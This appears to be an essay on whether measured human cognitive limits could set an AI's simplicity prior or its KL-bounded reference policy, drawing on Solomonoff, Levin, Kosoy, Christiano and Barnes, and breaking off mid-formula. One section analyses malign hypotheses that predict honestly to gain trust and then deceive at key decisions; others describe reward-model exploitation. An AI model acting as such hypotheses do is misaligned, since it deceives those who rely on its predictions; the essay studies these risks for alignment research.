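# Using measurements of human cognitive limits to set an AI's prior or reference policy

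## What would be measured, and what it would be used for

In statistics and machine learning, a prior is the set of probabilities a learner assigns to hypotheses before it sees any data. A reference policy is a trusted distribution over actions, often a model of how people behave, that designers train an AI system to stay near. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, would base the AI's prior on human assumptions or its reference policy on human behaviour. These proposals leave some numbers unspecified, such as how heavily to penalise a complicated hypothesis or how far from human behaviour is too far. Psychologists and neuroscientists have spent decades measuring how much people hold in mind, how many moves ahead they plan and which explanations they find simple. The question is whether any of those measurements could supply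 the missing numbers.

### Priors, evidence and length

Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag in which one coin in a hundred has two heads and the rest are fair. Before the first toss, the odds that the coin is two-headed are 1 to 99. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin lands heads half the time, so each head doubles the odds. After ten heads in a row, the odds are 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%. This is Bayesian updating, which multiplies the prior odds by how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other.

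A second observer thinks that only one coin in a million has two heads. After the same ten heads, this observer puts the probability that the coin is two-headed at 0.1%, and both observers have done the arithmetic correctly. After twenty heads the second observer's odds are roughly even, and after thirty both observers are nearly certain. Each doubling of the odds is one bit of evidence, so the observers started about 13 bits apart, and a long enough run of tosses makes that gap irrelevant.

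Nobody knows what distribution the laws of nature were drawn from, so a general-purpose learner has to get its prior from somewhere else. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed favouring hypotheses with short descriptions. A hypothesis written as a computer program of $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes Solomonoff induction in essentially these terms, as Bayesian prediction that considers every computable hypothesis under this prior. Ten extra bits of description divide a hypothesis's starting weight by 1,024, which can be offset by as much evidence as ten heads provide in the coin example.

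An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Binary Lambda Calculus* presents a tiny programming language that John Tromp invented to make the idea concrete. A 55-bit program in this language prints 65,536 ones, a string for which the compression tool gzip needs 344 bits. A record of 65,536 fair coin tosses would almost certainly have no program much shorter than itself. No procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case, so people who use it in practice have to approximate it (Kolmogorov, *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, 1968; Russian original 1965).

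### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on the language it is in. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, write the definition so that the dependence shows:

$$K_A(x) = \min\{|p| : A(p) = x\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $p$ that makes the reference machine $A$ output $x$. The reference machine amounts to a programming language.

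The invariance theorem limits how much the choice can matter. It concerns universal machines of the standard kind, which can run any other machine's programs once a fixed prefix stands in front of them. For any two such machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ with

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $V$'s language written in $U$'s language. Placing it in front of any program for $V$ gives a program that runs on $U$, so the shortest program on $U$ is never longer than the shortest on $V$ plus the interpreter. An interpreter in the opposite direction gives the same bound with $U$ and $V$ swapped. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as the example and notes that the constant may be large but is irrelevant once strings are long enough.

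Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" choices of machine to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which is negligible compared with the text of *War and Peace*, his example. But he doubted that anyone could single out one machine without "explicit arbitrariness". In a case Tromp worked out, an interpreter for a deliberately minimal language with eight commands takes 829 bits.

A difference of hundreds of bits has an enormous effect on a prior. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so if switching machines makes a hypothesis 100 bits longer, about the size of twelve typed characters, its weight falls by a factor of $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$. A difference of 829 bits would make the factor about $10^{249}$.

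Data can correct this when the hypotheses predict different observations. A hundred heads in a row gives a hundred bits of evidence that a coin always lands heads rather than being fair, and a large dataset contains far more. But suppose one hypothesis says that a long string of zeros will continue forever, and another says that it will continue until next Tuesday and then turn to ones. Both predict the data equally well until Tuesday, so no observation before then changes the ratio of their probabilities, and the choice of machine in effect settles the forecast. In a language with a built-in instruction for "zeros until Tuesday, ones after", the second hypothesis has the shorter program.

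Psychology experiments mostly use short strings, whose measured complexity can depend heavily on the choice of machine. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on measuring the complexity of short sequences, calls this choice a "fundamental problem" for them, because for any given sequence some machine makes it as simple as a sequence can be. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that the constant bounding the difference between machines can be arbitrarily large in practice and can swamp the complexity of a short string.

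The theorem does not determine which language to use, so somebody has to choose one. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) points out that the obvious candidate, a scientific language whose terms match the real divisions in nature, is unavailable to anyone setting a fundamental prior, since nobody has discovered it yet. On Pruss's account, scientific revolutions consist largely in creating a language in which the world has a simpler description. One alternative is to use the language that people think in. *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* treats human concepts as the programming language of a Solomonoff-style prior. An exotic situation needs a longer description in that language, with rare features and several caveats, so it starts with less weight. The essay also allows that people change their language after enough surprises, in which case a measurement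 would describe the language only as it was at the time.

A prior can penalise a program's running time as well as its length. Kolmogorov conceded that his measure ignores the work of running a program, and that some objects have very short programs that would take absurdly long to finish. Leonid Levin's variant, which Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mention, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. With logarithms to base two, doubling the running time adds the same penalty as one more bit of program. Priors that penalise time in a similar way are called speed priors, and a designer could instead set the penalty at two bits per doubling, or half a bit.

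### Keeping to a reference policy

A prior concerns what a system believes. A reference policy concerns what it does, and the usual yardstick is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure in bits of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a proposed policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

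where the sum runs over the available actions $a$.

Suppose a clerk who receives invoices that look slightly wrong queries 99 in 100 of them and pays the other one without asking. An AI that reproduces these frequencies has a divergence of zero. An AI that pays half the time has a divergence of $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.01) + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.99)$, about 2.33 bits, and one that always pays has a divergence of 6.64 bits. If the clerk pays only one such invoice in a million, the divergence of an AI that always pays rises to 19.9 bits. If the clerk never pays, any AI that sometimes does has an infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues interpret the divergence as the number of bits of evidence that someone watching the AI act can expect to gain for the correct conclusion that the AI, rather than the reference policy, is choosing.

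A limit of one bit per decision is loose, though. It would let the AI pay about 28 in 100 doubtful invoices where the clerk pays one in 100, and about 7 in 100 where the clerk pays one in a million.

Developers of language models already use this machinery in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective as expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The reason for the penalty is that the reward comes from a learned model of human ratings, which has errors that a system can exploit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the penalty keeps the system in the region where that reward model learned its job. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state the exact solution:

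$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Here $r(a)$ is the reward for action $a$. If the reference is the clerk who pays one invoice in 100, the AI is equally likely to pay or not pay when paying has a reward advantage of about $4.6\beta$. The formula does not determine the value of $\beta$. The reference policy in this kind of training is usually the same language model after it has learned to imitate high-quality demonstrations, so it is already a rough, indirect model of the people who wrote them.

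### Human assumptions and human limits

The reasons for giving a machine human-like assumptions mostly concern new situations. A person and an AI system can agree on every example so far and still generalise differently to the next one. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, suggests that the priors evolution gave people may be better than Solomonoff's on short histories. A pure simplicity prior may also favour malign hypotheses, which predict well because they contain an agent that aims to influence whoever relies on the predictions. Bricman (2022), in *Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice*, sketches a case in which the shortest account of the universe has some being running all possible worlds, and the AI ends up deferring to that being. One reason against using human assumptions is that they are often wrong.

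People also have limited memory and little time. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing "economic man", who knows the options and computes the best one, with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have. He argued that some of the constraints on a decision are within the decision-maker. A person selling a house, for example, may decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, without ranking all possible offers. In the middle of a chess game, there are about $10^{24}$ legal ways to play the next eight moves by each side. Simon tried a search that aims for clearly won positions and checks the opponent's replies, and it examined fewer than 100 continuations in each of two test positions. The study of agents with such limits is now called bounded rationality.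 Simon acknowledged that psychology could not yet supply the facts needed for a definitive theory, so he drew on common experience.

In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2019) set out to explain human cognition as the best use of limited computational resources. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, examines a related method in which modellers use the gap between ideal and observed behaviour to identify cognitive limits, such as limited memory.

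### Five parameters

Five quantities have to come from somewhere if an AI is to take its prior or its reference policy from people.

1. The description language is the reference machine, which determines which hypotheses count as short. Experiments on which concepts people learn fastest, and which patterns they call simple, might reveal the language people use.
2. The length penalty may be a strength, so much weight lost per bit, or a ceiling beyond which a hypothesis gets no weight at all. An experimenter might estimate it from how much better a complicated explanation has to fit the data before people prefer it.
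3. The price of computing time is what a hypothesis or a plan loses for each extra step of calculation. How long people think, and how many moves ahead they look, might put a figure on it when set against what further thought would have earned them.
4. The size of memory limits how much the system can hold and use at once. Tests of working memory, the small store of information that a person can keep in mind while using it, bear on this most directly.
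5. The permitted distance from the reference policy is either a limit in bits or a price such as $\beta$. The spread of choices among competent people who face the same decision might give it a natural scale.

The length penalty and the description language are hard to separate. Suppose people demand 10 extra bits of evidence before they accept an explanation that is 10 bits longer in the experimenter's description language. The experimenter would compute a penalty of one bit of evidence per bit of length. Another experimenter, using a description language that makes every explanation twice as long, would compute a penalty of half a bit from the same answers.

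### Three aims

Someone who measures human limits for use in an AI may want the AI to predict people, to reason as they do, or to stay within what they would do. In chess, these aims would lead to different programs. A program that predicts a beginner's moves needs a good model of the beginner's blunders, but it can play like a grandmaster. A program that reasons like the beginner looks perhaps two moves ahead and makes blunders of its own. A program that stays within what the beginner would do picks only moves the beginner might plausibly play, but it can search twenty moves deep to choose among them. The first program would use the beginner's search depth to model the beginner, while the second would use it to limit its own search. The third may not need the search depth, since it needs the probability that the beginner would play each move.

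Each aim has its own literature. On prediction, *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) offers robotics and control engineers models of how people decide and how they think about one another's decisions. On reasoning, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* proposes building the AI's prior from what its user believes, with hypotheses bounded in size. The KL penalty belongs to the literature on staying within bounds.

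Success at one aim does not guarantee success at another. Cohen and colleagues show that an AI can match a good predictor of a person's actions and still do things the person would never do. Suppose the clerk would never pay a doubtful invoice. A predictor trained on a limited number of the clerk's decisions cannot rule out payment, and might reasonably give it a probability of one in a thousand. An AI that pays one doubtful invoice in a thousand then has zero divergence from the predictor and infinite divergence from the clerk. The problem is most serious in unfamiliar situations, where a good predictor has to give some probability to many actions the person would never take, and a reward-seeking AI can exploit this. More records of the clerk's ordinary work do little to help, because the predictor's uncertainty is about situations that nobody has yet recorded.

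## Theory of simplicity priors with limits on length and time

In an unfamiliar situation, a predictor has to rely on its prior, and Solomonoff's prior gives weight to hypotheses that no person or computer could ever run. One remedy is to penalize hypotheses for running time, and the most obvious use for human data might be to set the size of that penalty. Another is to choose a description language in which every hypothesis takes little computation to use.

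### A price for running time

In symbols, Levin's cost is

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)\},$$

where the minimum is over programs $p$ that output $x$, $\ell(p)$ is the length in bits and $t(p)$ the number of steps. A prior with an adjustable price $\lambda$ gives each program the weight

$$w(p) = 2^{-\ell(p)}\, t(p)^{-\lambda}.$$

Each doubling of the running time then adds $\lambda$ bits to the penalty. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives Solomonoff's prior, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives Levin's penalty for running time.

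Suppose hypothesis A is 100 bits long and takes $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion, while hypothesis B is 120 bits long and takes $2^{10}$ steps, about a thousand. Both fit the data equally well. On length alone, A has $2^{20}$ times the weight of B, a factor of about a million. Levin's measure, length plus the base-2 logarithm of running time, is 140 bits for A and 130 for B, so B has $2^{10}$ times the weight of A. If the penalty is $\lambda$ bits per doubling of running time, the two have equal weight when $100 + 40\lambda = 120 + 10\lambda$, or $\lambda = 2/3$.

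One argument for adding exactly one bit per doubling of running time does not depend on facts about people. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, describes a search in which no candidate program gets more running time than its probability multiplied by the total search time. A program with probability $2^{-\ell}$ that needs $t$ steps can therefore finish only once the whole search has taken $2^{\ell}t$ steps, and the logarithm of that number is Levin's cost. The search would finish running B after $2^{130}$ steps and A after $2^{140}$.

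Schmidhuber's speed prior rests instead on an assumption about the world, that a machine with limited resources deterministically generates our observations. He postulates that the total prior probability of all strings that no method can compute within time $t$ is at most inversely proportional to $t$. His earlier *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* derives from this prior that the most likely continuation of a history comes from an algorithm that is both fast and short.

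A coin-tossing procedure defines the speed prior. The procedure builds a random program while running it, starting with an allowance of one step. Whenever the program has exceeded its allowance, a coin toss either doubles the allowance or ends the run. A coin toss also determines each new bit of the program, and adding that bit halves the allowance.

The coin tosses produce a particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Each of those bits halves the time allowance, so running the program for $t$ steps takes about $\ell + \log_2 t$ doublings, each with probability one half. The program's weight is therefore roughly $2^{-2\ell}/t$. Each extra bit of length lowers the weight by two bits and each doubling of time lowers it by one, so the penalty on time relative to length is half of Levin's. This is below the two thirds at which A and B change places. The total penalty, $2\ell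 + \log_2 t$, is 240 for A and 250 for B, which puts A ahead again by a factor of about $2^{10}$. The two penalties on time are both standard, but they rank A and B in opposite orders.

A prior that penalizes hypotheses for their running time can itself take very long to compute. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) gave the first results on how well such priors predict and how much computation they need. The paper's variant can predict sequences drawn from any distribution that an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time. But computing the variant takes more than polynomial time, and the paper's upper bound is doubly exponential. A bound of the form $2^{2^n}$ exceeds $10^{300}$ when $n$ is ten. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) continues the work on penalizing time by studying resource-aware objectives and Levin's guarantees, with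 language models in place of universal machines.

### What human data would have to show

To estimate how heavily people penalize time relative to length, an experimenter would need pairs of explanations that fit the evidence equally well, one shorter and the other quicker to use. A person who prefers B to A penalizes a doubling of time more than two thirds as much as a bit of length. Further pairs with different crossing points would narrow the range. To tell Levin's time penalty from the speed prior's, the experimenter needs pairs with crossing points between a half and one.

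Nobody can follow a hypothesis through $2^{40}$ steps, which would take about 35,000 years at one step per second. At the same rate, $2^{10}$ steps take 17 minutes, so an experiment could perhaps compare one-step explanations with thousand-step ones, a span of ten doublings. Penalties of half a bit and one bit per doubling would then differ by five bits in total, or a factor of 32 in weight, which a careful experiment might detect. The penalty over the other thirty doublings in the example would have to be extrapolated.

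The experimenter also has to define a step. Schmidhuber specifies a machine with several work tapes because a single tape can cause a quadratic slowdown. Squaring every running time doubles its logarithm, so A would have 80 doublings and B would have 20, and the crossing point would fall from two thirds to one third. A figure measured in people would mean little without a model of the brain as a computing machine, and the brain does many things at once.

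A deeper difficulty is that a person can avoid a slow hypothesis without thinking it improbable. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's weather by assuming it will be like today's may be quite sure that an enormous physical process produces the real weather. This person avoids computation because their own capacity is limited, whereas the speed prior penalises slow hypotheses on the assumption that the world itself takes little computation. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to ask people what they think is true as well as watch which method they use. An AI with more computing power than a person might reasonably adopt people's beliefs without adopting their limits on computation.

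### Optimising by the user's beliefs

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, makes the fullest case for giving an AI its user's prior. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy proposes a test of alignment called Criterion A, under which an AI is aligned to the extent that it maximises the expected value of the user's utility function, calculated using the user's beliefs. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is.

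The second half of the criterion has the AI start from the user's beliefs. Kosoy argues that the AI can still come to know more than the user, because it can then see much more evidence. A user has to choose which AI to run based on the user's current beliefs, and an AI with the same prior and more evidence is the best choice according to those beliefs. An AI that started from a different prior might settle on a hypothesis the user would never have endorsed, including one that contains a hostile agent.

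A difference between the AI's prior and the user's does little harm when the AI can learn from its mistakes. Suppose the user thinks opening a valve has a 10% chance of clearing a blocked pipe, and the AI thinks the chance is 90%. If they can close the valve again, one trial brings them close to agreement. But if opening it may burst the boiler, the AI opens it because of its prior and may learn of its mistake only after the boiler has burst. Learning theorists call such irreversible situations traps. In Kosoy's example, an agent has two possible actions, each leading to a state it can never leave, and two hypotheses disagree about which state is the good one. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good outcome under both hypotheses.

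It is less clear how close the priors need to be. Kosoy applies the criterion to a speculative protocol in which the AI works out which agents exist in each hypothesis about the universe, identifies its user among them and infers what the user wants. Kosoy expects the gap between the user's prior and the AI's to resemble the gap between two reference machines, and hopes it is not too large. Kosoy writes that the gap matters because the real world has traps, "but perhaps not critically". If it turned out to matter more, Kosoy would rely more on the prior inferred from the user, which differs from a prior built on average human capacities.

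Laboratory measurements might still be used later in Kosoy's plan, which has four steps: develop the mathematical theory, refine the protocol, answer the questions outside theoretical computer science that the design or its guarantees depend on, and then build the system. Elsewhere in the essay, Kosoy lists physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology as fields that might be needed to check whether a proof's assumptions hold in practice. The plan does not specify which human quantities would need to be measured, and it probably could not until the theory has parameters that need values.

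### Building the limits into the language

Kosoy is sceptical of penalising computation time in the way Schmidhuber does. Priors such as the speed prior typically give agents that are computable but still intractable. Ad hoc resource bounds work badly, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests this is because they may have nothing to do with how the language builds complicated hypotheses out of simple ones. Pseudorandom generators are another obstacle. They stretch a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses, but a Bayesian with a time-bounded version of Solomonoff's prior would have to distinguish them, because the string has a short, fast program. Kosoy once thought this ruled out any straightforward bounded version, but later conjectured that a suitably weakened guarantee might still hold.

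Kosoy calls the alternative a frugal universal prior. It should give more weight to hypotheses with simpler descriptions and be rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world. For each hypothesis, a nearly optimal plan should take polynomial time to find. Where there are no traps, an efficient learning algorithm with a good bound on its losses should also exist.

These demands conflict because realistic models are so large. A world of 100 objects with two possible states each has $2^{100}$ states, and standard planning methods need time that grows with the number of states. A frugal language therefore has to exploit structure, such as parts that do not interact or events that unfold on different time scales. One candidate language in the essay has only two operations, one for each of these kinds of structure, and the optimal plan for any hypothesis written in it can be computed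 in time polynomial in the length of the description. Nobody has yet shown that such a language is rich enough.

Kosoy's *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) makes progress on a simpler problem, predicting the next symbol of a deterministic sequence. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with computable measures. One is the size of the smallest straight-line program, a list of rules that each join earlier pieces together. For example, if the first rule joins 0 and 1, and each later rule joins two copies of the previous result, twenty rules produce a sequence of more than a million symbols. For a sequence of length $n$ with a smallest program of size $m$, Kosoy's predictor makes $O(m \log n)$ mistakes and uses a similar amount of memory. In the example, $m\log_2 n$ is about 400, so the number of mistakes is at most a constant times 400 in about a million predictions.

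The paper also shows exactly which complexity measures allow this kind of learning. A measure must not count too many sequences as simple. The logarithm of the number of sequences with complexity at most $m$ may grow only about as fast as $m$, up to logarithmic factors. A mathematician can therefore check a proposed measure by counting these sequences.

Another measure is the number of states in the smallest automaton, a very simple kind of machine, that can work out any symbol of a sequence from its position written in base $k$, where $k$ is a free parameter. The Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 01101001, needs only two states in base two, because each symbol shows whether its position has an odd number of ones in binary. But a sequence's complexity can change greatly with the base, and Kosoy calls this a serious problem for practical use because there is usually no way to pick out a preferred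 $k$. Kosoy therefore moves to straight-line programs, which are never much larger than the automaton in any base, so a predictor that does well by that measure does well for every $k$ at once. An experimenter might instead have proposed finding the base that suits human perception.

The sequels again leave some choices to the designer. Kosoy's *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) builds sequences by interleaving shorter ones, and the designer fixes in advance how many pieces the program may interleave at a time. That restriction gives a predictor that runs in nearly linear time with very little memory on highly structured sequences, but the measure is less expressive than the one in the previous paper. Kosoy leaves open whether this trade-off is unavoidable. If it is, someone will have to decide how much expressiveness to give up for speed, and human performance might offer one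 reference point. The results so far concern deterministic sequences, with no actions and no traps, so they are still far from the prior that Criterion A needs.

### Hypotheses with agents inside them

Malign hypotheses are the main reason to worry about small differences between priors. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the argument using the task of predicting what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. A second simulates our whole universe from its beginning and then finds the keyboard. It may be shorter, because a universe can have simpler starting conditions than a room. A third simulates another universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. If that universe has simple enough laws, the third program could be the shortest. The inhabitants could then predict correctly until they gained credibility, and change the output when a decision they cared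 about came up.

The essay roughly estimates the sizes involved. Programmers who compete to write short code have written the Game of Life, a simple grid world in which complicated patterns can grow, in as few as six bytes in a suitable language. A starting pattern on an eight-by-eight grid takes eight more bytes, and an instruction for reading off a cell takes perhaps two. Allowing for error, the essay suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with agents in it, compared with at least a million bytes for the information a real predictor would have when it made an important decision. These are guesses, and the weakest is that a pattern on 64 cells could give rise to intelligent life.

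A short program for a universe does not by itself give the malign hypothesis an advantage, because the honest hypothesis can be short too. The malign hypothesis's supposed advantage is that it can leave out information its inhabitants can work out for themselves. They can infer that their predictions matter only where someone relies on a prior that gives them a lot of weight, and they can concentrate on those cases. The essay estimates that this is worth a factor of a million to a billion, and that concentrating on important decisions adds a factor of a thousand, for a total of about 30 to 40 bits.

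A program that predicts honestly and then switches to dishonest predictions needs no extra length for the switch, because the switch follows from the inhabitants' plans, which follow from the laws of their universe. This is the reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that stays honest.

A penalty on running time looks like a natural defence against malign hypotheses that simulate a universe, because such simulations take a very long time. At one bit per doubling of running time, the penalty cancels a 40-bit advantage once the malign hypothesis takes $2^{40}$ times as long to run as the honest one. At half a bit per doubling, it has to take $2^{80}$ times as long. If nothing else mattered, safety would depend on the size of the penalty, and there would be a strong reason to get it right.

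*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives a reason to doubt that the defence works with any such time penalty. A hypothesis could contain a compact, efficient reasoner that works out in the abstract what such agents would want, without simulating the other universe step by step. A commenter objected that the reasoner would still have to simulate the agents to know what they would output, and neither side proved its case. The same post mentions a much harsher penalty on time. In a neural network that never reuses a parameter, every step of computation needs its own parameters, so longer computations need longer descriptions. A calculation of $2^{10}$ steps then needs at least 1,024 parameters, whereas Levin's measure would add ten bits. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose writing prompted much of this debate, thought such networks were probably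 benign. People certainly reuse what they know, so human data would not support this penalty.

### How close a written prior has to be

In an online argument with Kosoy, Christiano expressed the worry as the ratio of the malign hypotheses' prior weight to the true hypothesis's, and gave significant probability to its being $2^{100}$ or more. The resources needed to run the AI under the scheme they were discussing could grow in proportion to this ratio, so a ratio that large would make the scheme useless.

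Kosoy proposed rebuilding the prior in two parts. The first covers physics, where people expect short laws that may take a lot of computing. The second covers what Kosoy called bridge rules, which pick out an observer's experiences from everything else in the universe. These rules may be complicated but should be easy to compute. The prior would draw the physics from Solomonoff's distribution, then draw a random automaton, probably a large one, to translate the physics into observations. A malign hypothesis gains by making the bridge rules shorter, but it would lose that advantage if every hypothesis had a generous allowance for them.

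Christiano had considered a similar idea and found a problem with giant universes that carry out every possible computation, where the bridge rules then select the convenient one. Kosoy replied that this selection would be improbable. Picking out an $n$-bit program requires a particular automaton with about $n$ states, and the chance of finding it inside a random automaton with $m$ states is about $m^{-n}$. For a 100-bit program and a thousand states, that is $10^{-300}$, whereas the probability of writing the program down directly is about $10^{-30}$.

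Christiano objected more broadly that repairs of this kind require a very close match between the prior that people write down and the one they really have. An attacker might exploit any mismatch, and Christiano expected several, including the choice of programming language and philosophical mistakes. Christiano preferred to make the AI good enough at reasoning to notice whatever an attacker inside a hypothesis could notice. Kosoy thought that most mismatches would be harmless, because agents who evolved in a universe that suits a biased prior would tend to share the bias and target universes like their own. In Kosoy's view, the match only had to be "good enough", like the match between two reference machines that are not too strange.

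The estimates support Christiano on this point. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, and Christiano's ratio is only about 100, so two machines can be close by Kosoy's standard and still differ by more than enough to let a malign hypothesis determine the decision. Kosoy's best reply is that only some differences matter. If changing machines adds 300 bits to both the true hypothesis and the malign one, their ratio stays the same, and Kosoy has an argument, though no proof, that most biases work roughly this way.

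This is discouraging for measurement, because an experiment could help only if it fixed the relative weight of an ordinary account of the world and one that includes simulators to within a few tens of bits. Laboratory participants can say which of two patterns looks simpler, but they have no settled habits about simulated universes to measure.

### A prior sized to the user's beliefs

The proposal to build an AI's prior from its user's beliefs explicitly includes measured human quantities. This epistemic state prior would model the user as assigning a probability to each statement at each moment, rather than as a program that generates their behaviour. The user could type claims about their own beliefs, for instance that they would probably repeat a given sentence if asked, and the AI would treat these as evidence. Where evidence is missing, the AI would assume that beliefs tend to stay the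 same from one moment to the next and tend towards logical consistency without reaching it.

Two numbers then limit the size of the description: how many bits of information the user's beliefs contain beyond what the default assumptions imply, and how many bits change each second. Each number is the center of a bell curve, so the prior gives the most weight to a user of about the estimated size, whereas an ordinary simplicity prior would favor the smallest user that fits. This difference could matter for malign hypotheses, which are dangerous because they are short. A ceiling on length would not exclude them, but an expected size might make them less probable. Nobody has shown that it would, and it might not, because a short program can produce an elaborate imitation of a person's beliefs.

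The width of the bell curve matters as much as its centre. If the estimate is wrong by ten standard deviations, the true description of the user is penalised about 72 bits more than a rival at the estimate, which exceeds the advantage that *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* attributes to malign hypotheses. Psychologists and neuroscientists have published estimates of storage in bits and throughput in bits per second, but the proposal needs the amount of information in a set of beliefs given a particular list of assumptions, and that amount changes with the list. The proposal's author calls the mathematics a sketch and worries that one version of the consistency rule would indirectly reintroduce the weighting of programs by length.

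Limits on understanding might also help a designer infer the other half of Criterion A, the user's utility function. The pseudonymous writer Q Home claims that human comprehension sets a bound on human values. If so, the designer could discard any candidate utility function that depends on distinctions no person could grasp. However, people care about things they do not understand. A patient who wants a tumour gone would want the AI to attend to molecular details the patient could never follow. People also come to value new things as they learn. A bound based on what someone understands today would at most apply to how they describe their goals.

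### The prior people have and the prior they would endorse

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, shares Kosoy's view that an AI should act on human beliefs. His essay *Policy Alignment* imagines an AI that has learned the human utility function perfectly but has a very different prior from humans. A plan looks excellent to the AI and disastrous to the humans, and there is no time to test who is right. An AI that maximises human utility according to its own beliefs would carry out the plan, but one that does what the humans would want, given their beliefs, would not.

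A commenter answered that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should surely buy a ticket, even if its owner thinks tickets are a waste of money. Demski replied that this depends on whether the owner has reason to think the AI is reliable about lotteries. If so, the owner's beliefs favour letting the AI buy the ticket. If not, the owner has good reason not to want an AI that overrides people whenever it is confident. This seems right, though it makes the answer depend on how well people judge the reliability of their machines.

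The obvious objection to using a human prior is that human beliefs are often bad. Demski later replied that the AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, which may be quite different from one extracted from their behaviour or their brains. For example, someone who believes in ghosts also has views about how to revise a belief when part of it turns out to refer to nothing, and the AI should learn those views too.

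This distinction makes measured limits much less appealing. Suppose experiments show that people give up on any explanation with more than a certain number of parts. Few people would endorse that limit as a rule about what is true, since they accept long proofs after writing them down and checking them line by line. But most people probably would endorse a preference for fewer parts when two explanations fit equally well. The limit and the preference produce the same behaviour in an experiment that records choices. Demski also notes that observing choices alone is not enough to separate a person's probabilities from their values, since ignoring a possibility looks the same whether the person thinks it unlikely or does not care what happens in it.

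### Asking people instead of measuring them

Christiano's proposal for learning the prior elicits people's assumptions by asking them for judgements. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with Christiano at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Suppose all the labelled photographs of huskies show them on snow, but the system will later be given photographs of huskies on grass. A neural network may learn that "husky" means an image with a white lower half. A person would find it far more plausible that "husky" means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, but the people available do not know the breeds, and real datasets can be too big for anyone to study.

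The method searches for a text $z$ of instructions and background facts that maximises

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z).$$

The first term is how plausible a human finds the text. The second is how well a human who assumes the text is true would predict each label $y_i$ from its photograph $x_i$. Neural networks learn to imitate both judgements, so that the search can evaluate millions of texts. People then use the highest-scoring text to label some of the new photographs, and another network learns to label the rest as they would.

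Here the snow rule and the wolf-like description fit the old photographs equally well, so the first term determines which one scores higher. If people find the description a thousand times more plausible, the snow rule would have to predict the labels ten bits better to score higher. This comparison doesn't require choosing a description language, counting the bits in either text or setting a penalty per bit. Barnes does not expect people to state such probabilities directly, so they would say which of two texts is more plausible, and a network would fit a scale to their answers.

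Human limits are an obstacle here because a text that captured everything a vision network knows would be extremely long, and some of that knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes suggests that $z$ might include a neural network with written notes on what its parts detect, so that a person can use a detector for floppy ears without following the arithmetic. For texts too long to read, the person would rely on AI assistants to find the relevant passages or debate them. Designers could use a measurement of working memory to decide how much to show a judge at once, but not to determine whether the judge finds the snow rule plausible.

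The search can also find texts that score well by exploiting errors in the network that imitates human judgements of plausibility. Barnes's procedure therefore keeps collecting human judgements on the texts the search is producing and retrains the network on them. Barnes describes the scheme as closer to a research proposal than an algorithm. The main open question is whether any text or annotated network can represent what a large model has learned in a form that a person can judge.

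## Theory of policies kept close to human behaviour

Designers can also penalize an AI for departing from a trusted default policy, without changing its beliefs. A theory of how people make decisions when thinking takes effort uses the same mathematics for this penalty, so designers might measure the penalty in people and apply it to an AI.

### One formula with two uses

Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that a decision-maker takes action $x$ by default, and let $U(x)$ be what the action gains. The task is to choose new probabilities $q(x)$ that maximise

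$$\sum_x q(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

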